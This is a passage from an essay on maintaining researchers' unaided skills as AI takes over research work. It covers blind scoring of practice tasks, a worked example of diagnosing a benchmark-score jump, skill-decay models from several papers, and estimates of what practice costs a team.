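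Scorers are also inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles. Goldberg built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because they applied the same weights to the evidence every time. Scorers should therefore give points for separate items, with the points fixed in advance, instead of one mark for their overall impression.

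Most sampled tasks come from current work, so peers will have to score them. The laboratory should mix in some tasks with known answers without telling the scorers which they are. If the scorers give high marks to a wrong answer on one of these, it should trust their other marks less.

### Fitting the task into half a day

AI systems now complete tasks that would take a person many hours, so a researcher who had to finish a randomly drawn task unaided could lose most of a week. Half a day is a more realistic limit for a session. Ericsson and colleagues cite training studies in which the benefit of practice shrank beyond two hours a day and essentially disappeared beyond four. These studies involved regular practice, often of skills such as typing, so their results may not apply to occasional research sessions. But many successful novelists also write for about four hours a day, with a break.

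The half-day has to contain the part of the project that requires the most judgement. *AI for Auto-Research* locates the intellectual value of research in activities such as forming hypotheses, diagnosing failures, interpreting results and responding to criticism, and warns that a junior researcher who delegates the planning of experiments may not learn what makes evidence decisive. Three kinds of task fit the time:

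- **Designing a control.** The researcher gets a claim and a planned experiment, and works out which comparison would show that the claim is false.
- **Diagnosing a failed training run.** They get the logs, the settings and the last version that worked, and look for the cause.
- **Checking a statistical claim.** They get a dataset and one sentence from a draft paper, and decide whether the data support the sentence.

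Cutting research into parts removes some of the hardest judgements. Whoever prepares the task has already noticed that something needs attention, which is often the difficult step in real work. The researcher doesn't choose the question or decide whether to give up on an approach after two bad weeks. They also don't see the consequences of early decisions, such as a control that looked adequate in the afternoon but turns out to be useless when the data arrive a month later.

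A laboratory can recover some of this by giving the researcher the raw material as it was before anyone had identified a problem, much as the FAA wants a test of a manual approach to begin during the descent. It can also run one small project from question to conclusion over several consecutive sessions. Neither will reproduce the judgement needed to run a year-long project.

### An illustrative session: a score that jumped

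In this invented example, a laboratory trains language models and tests each version on the same 500 maths problems. Version A scored 62% and version B scored 71%, although the only intended change was a small batch of extra training data. The draw gives the task of explaining the increase to a researcher who would normally hand it to a coding agent.

**Assignment.** At nine o'clock the researcher receives the answers from versions A and B, the logs, and the evaluation code with its change history. A colleague has removed an AI agent's notes on the jump in score. The researcher has to work out why the score rose and whether B is better than A.

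**Prediction.** Before opening the files, the researcher adapts Klein's premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and spends two minutes writing down why. The researcher imagines that the improvement has turned out to be false and lists possible reasons. They then give each explanation a probability: 50% for a real improvement, 20% for test problems that leaked into the training data, 20% for a change in the scoring and 10% for chance. They also write down what evidence would confirm each one.

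**Diagnosis.** The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 3 percentage points, so a 9-point jump is unlikely to be chance. The researcher spends an hour searching the training data for test problems and finds none. They then notice that the file for A contains 500 marks and the file for B only 435. According to the log, B ran out of time on the other 65 problems. The code's history shows that someone changed the evaluation between the two tests to skip unfinished problems instead of marking them wrong.

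B solved 309 problems, which is 71% of 435 but only 61.8% of 500. A had solved 310. At half past twelve, the researcher hands in the conclusion that the new scoring rule caused the jump and that B is no better than A.

**Score.** Two colleagues mark the work without knowing who did it, and they agree on every item. The laboratory's pass mark is 7.

| Item | Points available | Points given |
|---|---|---|
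| Prediction includes the true cause and a way to test it | 2 | 2 |
| Finds the change in scoring | 3 | 3 |
| Applies both scoring rules to both versions | 2 | 0 |
| Explains why B left so many problems unfinished | 2 | 0 |
| Conclusion goes no further than the evidence | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 |

The researcher never applied the new rule to A, which had left only 10 problems unfinished. Excluding those would have raised A's score to just 63.3%, so the rule made a large difference only because B ran out of time so often. The scorers find that B writes much longer answers, apparently because the extra training data contained long worked solutions. When they rerun the test with twice the time, B solves 339 problems (67.8%) and A solves 313 (62.6%). That gap is too small to be conclusive with 500 problems, but B may well be better, and the laboratory could have discarded it because of the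 researcher's conclusion.

The scorers also mark the prediction with a Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. They count the change in scoring as the true cause, because the jump vanishes under the old rule:

(0.5 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.94

A lower score is better, and giving each of the four explanations 25% would have scored 0.75. A single score means little, because things with a 20% probability happen quite often. If the researcher keeps giving a high probability to an improvement being real and it turns out not to be, they are too ready to believe good news.

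The day after a poor result, one of the scorers goes through the notes with the researcher to find out what went wrong. Someone who had never learned how the evaluation code works would need teaching, and someone who ran out of time might only need a smaller task. This researcher knew the code and had half an hour left, but stopped at the first explanation that fitted.

Over the next few weeks, the researcher gets four short tasks with known answers. The obvious explanation accounts for only part of the result in three of them, but for all of it in the fourth, so that the researcher doesn't learn to always say there must be more. These tasks provide the repetition and quick feedback that the original session lacked. If the researcher still stops too early, a colleague rechecks their reviews of evaluation results until they improve.

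## How much practice is enough and what it costs

Nobody has measured the smallest share of tasks that researchers must do unaided to keep up a skill, just as nobody has found evidence for a quota of manual flying. A simple model still shows what a laboratory would have to measure.

### An illustrative model with two rates

Let S be a person's skill at one kind of task, from 0 (none) to 1 (as good as they can get). Let q be the practice share, measured here as a fraction of their working time on that kind of task. Practice builds skill at a rate a, and skill fades at a rate b during the rest of the time:

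dS/dt = aq(1 − S) − b(1 − q)S

The first term is the gain from practice, which shrinks as the person nears full skill. The second is the loss from disuse, which grows with the amount there is to lose. Skill settles where the two are equal, at

S* = aq ÷ (aq + b(1 − q))

This level depends only on the practice share and the ratio a/b. A ratio of 20 means that, for someone at half skill, an hour of practice adds as much skill as 20 hours of disuse remove. Holding skill at 0.9 then requires a practice share of about 31%, or about 8% if the ratio is 100, but both ratios are guesses.

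The model also treats all time spent supervising AI as disuse. If an hour of supervision instead does a tenth as much for the skill as an hour of unaided work, the required share of working time falls from 31% to 23% at a ratio of 20, and from 8% to nothing at a ratio of 100. So even if the equation is correct, the right amount of practice could be anywhere from none to nearly a third of working time. The equation also leaves out the benefit of spacing practice out.

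A share of practice time that is too low can look adequate for a long time. Suppose a skill would halve in three years without practice, and a/b is 20. Someone who starts at full skill and practises 2% of the time will be at 0.81 after one year and 0.43 after five, and would eventually level off at about 0.29. Good scores in the first year are therefore weak evidence that a laboratory has chosen a high enough share.

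### Better automated checks, weaker reviewers

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff look for errors with an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. The staff lose 15% of their skill each period. They can restore it through dedicated training or by doing some of the routine work by hand, which the paper calls practice. The organisation pays for all the harm its missed errors cause, so it has no reason to be careless, and it chooses whatever minimises the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors.

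The model measures skill with d′, the measure of how well someone tells flawed work from sound work. If the sources of evidence are independent, their squares add up:

total d′² = baseline + human capability + checker's own d′²

The baseline is how well people do the task without training for it. With a good checker, detection is already close to 100%, so extra human skill prevents few errors while the checker works, and the organisation therefore maintains less of that skill.

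| Checker's own d′² | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with checker | Errors caught when checker first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker is acting reasonably by its own standard, because over a long run of periods with and without a working checker it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the worst checker. Its reviewers are nearly useless on the day the checker fails, but they recover quickly because retraining starts at once. In research, retraining might start much later, because an AI checker can stop catching a certain kind of error without anyone noticing.

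Gan and Gan would set the minimum amount of practice by a target for the share of errors reviewers can catch without the checker, not by hours. Reviewers need a capability of about 2.46 to catch half of all errors while wrongly rejecting 5% of sound work. The organisation in the middle row maintains this capability by keeping 31% of its routine work for practice and adding some training. (The match with the 31% in the simpler model is a coincidence.) Imposing this target on the organisation with the best checker would raise its costs by about 15%. Catching 90% of errors would take 3.4 times the capability. Staff couldn't sustain that even by doing all the routine work by hand, so they would also need a lot of dedicated training.

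Reviewers also need some skill in reserve if retraining takes time to work. If they lose 10% of their capability each period, and new training first helps in the fourth period after the failure, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37 times the capability they need. A laboratory needs less reserve skill if its reviewers accept more false alarms during an interruption. When the reviewers in the bottom row wrongly reject 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, but somebody then has to recheck the sound work they rejected.

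None of these rates comes from data, so the 31% is not an estimate for any real workplace. Even the direction of the result depends on people and checkers being substitutes. If a better checker produces evidence that only an expert can interpret, it could make human skill more valuable.

The most useful part of the paper for a laboratory may be its method for measuring the missing rates, which are how fast skill is lost and how much practice helps. Staff repeatedly take a detection test without AI, and the laboratory estimates how each score depends on the previous score and on the practice and training recorded since then. The test needs many cases, because even 100 flawed and 100 sound examples are too few to detect one person's loss over one period.

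### When people delegate more as they get worse

So far the practice share has been fixed, but people left to themselves will adjust it. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, start from a model that settles at the same S* as the one above when delegation is fixed. They then let people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do:

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

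p is the share of work delegated, A is the AI's skill, and κ sets how fast people change their habits. The brackets compare how far the person and the AI fall short of perfect work. Someone who is worse than the AI delegates more and so practises less. If they already delegate a lot, their skill falls and they delegate even more. If they delegate little enough, they can keep improving until they overtake the AI, and then they delegate less.

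People end up in one of two stable states, with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each state, so two people who begin with almost the same skill and habits can end up in different states. A more capable AI shifts the boundary so that more people lose their skill.

The paper doesn't give a minimum practice share, and its default settings would be a poor source for one because they correspond to an a/b of 0.5, at which a person would have to do 95% of the work by hand to hold a skill of 0.9. But the feedback is a good reason to fix the share in advance. If nobody may delegate more than 95% of their work, their skill can't settle below the level that 5% practice sustains, which is 0.51 when a/b is 20 and 0.84 when it is 100. Huang and Vishnoi consider making delegation less attractive, for example by adding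 a penalty for it, but people could still respond by delegating everything. A compulsory random draw keeps some practice going even when the AI is better at every task.

### Whether a lost skill can come back

The zero-skill outcome in Huang and Vishnoi's model is permanent because they multiply the whole rate of change of skill by the current skill level, S, so someone with no skill can't learn, however much they practise. Huang and Vishnoi describe this as a way to keep skill between 0 and 1, not as a finding about people. When they let people learn from the AI's output, the low outcome rises above zero.

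Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put more weight on the same idea. In the letters used above, their equation for skill is

dS/dt = aq(S + 0.01)(1 − S) − b(1 − q)S

The 0.01 lets a person with no skill learn, but very slowly. Park and colleagues simulate 100 people who start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate more when the AI outperforms them or when others delegate. Average skill stays above 0.8 as long as the AI's capability is below 0.80, where 1 is a human expert, but falls to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. From benchmark scores, they estimate GPT-4's capability at 0.86 in March 2023, so current systems would be far past the threshold, though they call the threshold a hypothesis.

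They also simulate compulsory practice with an AI capability of 0.90. Average skill ends at 0.16 with no practice requirement, 0.22 with 10% practice, 0.31 with 20% and 0.53 with 40%. The claim in the abstract that 20% practice preserves 92% more capability is correct relative to no requirement, but 0.31 is less than 40% of the skill people started with. With these settings, a laboratory that practised two days a week would still lose about a third of its skill.

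The settings are very pessimistic, because the learning rate is only 0.5 to 5 times the forgetting rates the paper tries, far below the ratios of 20 and 100. Park and colleagues estimate forgetting rates for four fields, each from a single reported decline. For medicine they use the fall in detection at the Polish clinics, which may not be a loss of skill. For education they use Bastani's school experiment, in which students failed to learn something new.

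The claim that lost skill is practically irrecoverable is weaker still. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 time units, but their supplement gives about 2,000. Solving their equation for someone who stops delegating altogether gives about 92 units for skill to rise from zero to 0.5, less than half the length of the simulations in which skill collapses. The simpler model at the start of this section gives 14 units with the same learning rate, so one change to the learning term makes recovery more than six times slower.

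Evidence on relearning also counts against a point of no return. In both papers, a former expert whose skill has fallen to zero learns no faster than a complete beginner, but real people usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Even a former expert who had to start from scratch could learn the skill again, as beginners do. Permanent loss is more plausible for a whole institution, where the last people who could teach a method may have left. A laboratory could protect itself against that with far less practice than it would take to maintain everyone's skills.

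The learning term also affects how much skill a small practice share would sustain. This table shows that skill level for a fixed share under each equation.

| Practice share | a/b = 20, simple model | a/b = 20, Park and colleagues' equation | a/b = 100, simple model | a/b = 100, Park and colleagues' equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
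| 10% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

If people learn quickly compared with how fast they forget, the choice of equation hardly matters. Otherwise, a practice share of 2% or 5% could be nearly useless. The simple model probably overestimates how much very rusty people gain from practice, since someone who can't begin a statistical analysis won't learn much from an afternoon alone with one. Park and colleagues' equation underestimates the gain for people who once had the skill.

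### When AI rarely fails

Workers also get unplanned practice when an AI system breaks down and they have to take over. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that decides how engaged its workers should be in work that AI could do. Engagement can mean anything from closer review to doing the work by hand. A worker's skill holds steady when engagement is

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

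where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is the rate at which skill erodes and φ is the rate of learning. With the values the paper uses in its figures (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), a worker needs 55% engagement if the AI fails half the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. More reliable AI therefore requires more engagement to hold the same skill.

This result depends on the assumption that workers learn only when the AI sometimes fails. The paper also considers other ways of learning. If workers learn from an AI that works, the same two rates give a required engagement of 37.5% at every level of reliability. Engagement includes reviewing the AI's work, so neither set of figures is the share of work done as unaided practice. The model covers only workers who are less skilled than the AI, and assumes that more skilled workers keep their skill.

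Researchers shouldn't rely on AI failures for practice. Randomly chosen tasks provide practice on schedule whether or not the AI has failed, so the share of tasks they must do unaided needn't rise as AI improves.

In the model, however, a firm whose workers can't leave engages them less when it expects AI to fail less often, because it will seldom need them to take over. If workers can change jobs, the firm risks paying for skills that a competitor will use, but it also has another reason to keep them engaged, since people prefer jobs that build their skills. Offering practice time might therefore help a laboratory somewhat when it competes for researchers.

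### What practice would cost a team of 40

Suppose each of 40 researchers works 220 days a year, or 8,800 days in total. The cost in output is less than the time spent on practice, because a sampled task is real work that somebody had to do anyway. If the task takes k times as long without AI, then

output forgone = practice days × (1 − 1/k)

measured in days of ordinary work with AI.

| Practice share | Researcher-days a year | Days per person | Output forgone if k = 2 | Output forgone if k = 10 |
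|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 176 | 4.4 | 88 days | 158 days |
| 5% | 440 | 11 | 220 days | 396 days |
| 10% | 880 | 22 | 440 days | 792 days |

In half-day sessions, a 2% practice share is about nine sessions per person a year, 5% is 22, and 10% is 44, or nearly one a week. METR's latest estimate, which it thinks is too low, was that AI cut the time per task by 18% for its returning programmers. At that rate, the team would lose only about 79 days of output with a 5% share. However much faster AI makes people, the share of output lost can't exceed the practice share. With exercises that have known answers, the team loses the full practice time, because they produce nothing the laboratory needs.

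If marking and feedback take two hours for each half-day session, they add 50% to the time spent on practice, or 220 days a year at a 5% share. But colleagues who mark without using AI are practising their own judgement, so the laboratory could reasonably count some of those hours towards their share. The laboratory may also lose less output than the table shows if AI agents keep running while people practise, although the agents' results will then wait longer for review.

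The team could use the same 176 days to have everyone practise 2% of the time or to have eight people practise 10% of the time. In the simple model with a ratio of 100, the first plan holds everyone at 0.67, while the second holds eight people at 0.92 and lets the rest decline. The second plan is better if the laboratory can send every important review to those eight, but worse if serious errors turn up in work that nobody thought important.

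Whether the practice is worthwhile depends on the errors it prevents. Suppose the team reviews 1,000 AI-produced analyses a year, 50 of them seriously flawed, and a 5% practice share raises the proportion of flaws they catch from 70% to 80%. They catch five more flaws but lose 396 days of output, or about 79 days per flaw. The practice is worthwhile if a missed flaw would typically waste more than about four months of one researcher's time. That seems plausible for an error that changes the direction of a whole project and unlikely for a mistake in a minor chart. The ten-point improvement is invented, and no experiment has shown that unaided research produces one.

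A laboratory that counts only its own wasted time will also practise too little if other people rely on its results. With the middle checker in Gan and Gan's table, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors keeps so little skill that it catches 23% of them when the checker fails, instead of 50%. This matters most for work such as safety assessments, where outsiders may bear most of the harm from a missed error.

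### Whether the skill will still be needed

Early programmers wrote assembly language, a readable form of a processor's own instructions. Compilers now produce those instructions from more convenient languages, and most programmers can't write assembly and don't miss it. Some of Anthropic's staff see their own fading coding skills the same way. If they are right, the team would lose 88 to 158 days of output a year with even a 2% practice share, and would get no benefit from it.

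The comparison with compilers works well for some research tasks. A compiler follows a precise definition of what each program means, and people can test whether the compiled program behaves correctly. Plotting code and formal proofs that software can verify are similar enough that a laboratory can drop them from its practice list. But no comparable specification defines when an experiment supports a claim or when a safety assessment has left out something important, so people who stop practising those judgements can't rely on one to catch their errors.

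Park and colleagues offer a different explanation of why people could safely give up some skills. In their model, a calculator does little damage because they assume it takes over only about 1% of cognitive tasks, compared with 80% for AI. They also test the idea that people can shift their effort to higher-level work. When all the time freed from one skill goes into a second, total capability ends up slightly higher than without AI, but only until AI becomes good at the second skill too. Moving to higher-level work therefore makes sense as long as people remain better than AI at some of it.

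Gan and Gan's numbers support the objection. With their best checker working, reviewers with a capability of 2.46 would miss about 4 errors in 1,000, and reviewers with no special skill would miss about 9. When the checker fails, the same two groups would miss 500 and 874 in 1,000. If the checker hardly ever fails, the skill is worth very little. Gan and Gan assume, however, that people and the checker make independent mistakes and that the laboratory knows how good its checker is. An AI checker that misses the same kinds of errors as the AI researcher will be worse than it looks, and people who can see those errors will be worth more.

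The best reply to the objection is that practice is worthwhile only while human judgement can still change a decision. Someone has to review the result in time, have the power to reject it, and be right often enough to justify the delay. Singh and colleagues report that AI generates about three-quarters of Google's new code and that engineers approve it, but this approval protects users only if the engineers sometimes find real faults. Gan and Gan also accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a second good checker or can safely wait until the first one is working again.

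A laboratory can test this on its own decisions by recording each time a reviewer's objection changed what happened and checking later whether the objection was right. If reviewers keep finding serious errors that the automated checks missed, their skill is still useful. If their objections are usually wrong or arrive too late, the laboratory should spend the money on a better independent check. A year without objections is harder to interpret, because there may have been nothing to find or the reviewers may no longer be able to find it. The laboratory can plant known errors to learn which is true.

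Even if the record suggests that a skill is no longer useful, it is risky for everyone to stop practicing at once, because the automated checks may later fail on a new kind of problem. Keeping two or three people in practice takes little time and means someone can retrain the others. Before those few people stop too, the laboratory should know how long it would take to rebuild the skill and which decisions it could postpone until then.
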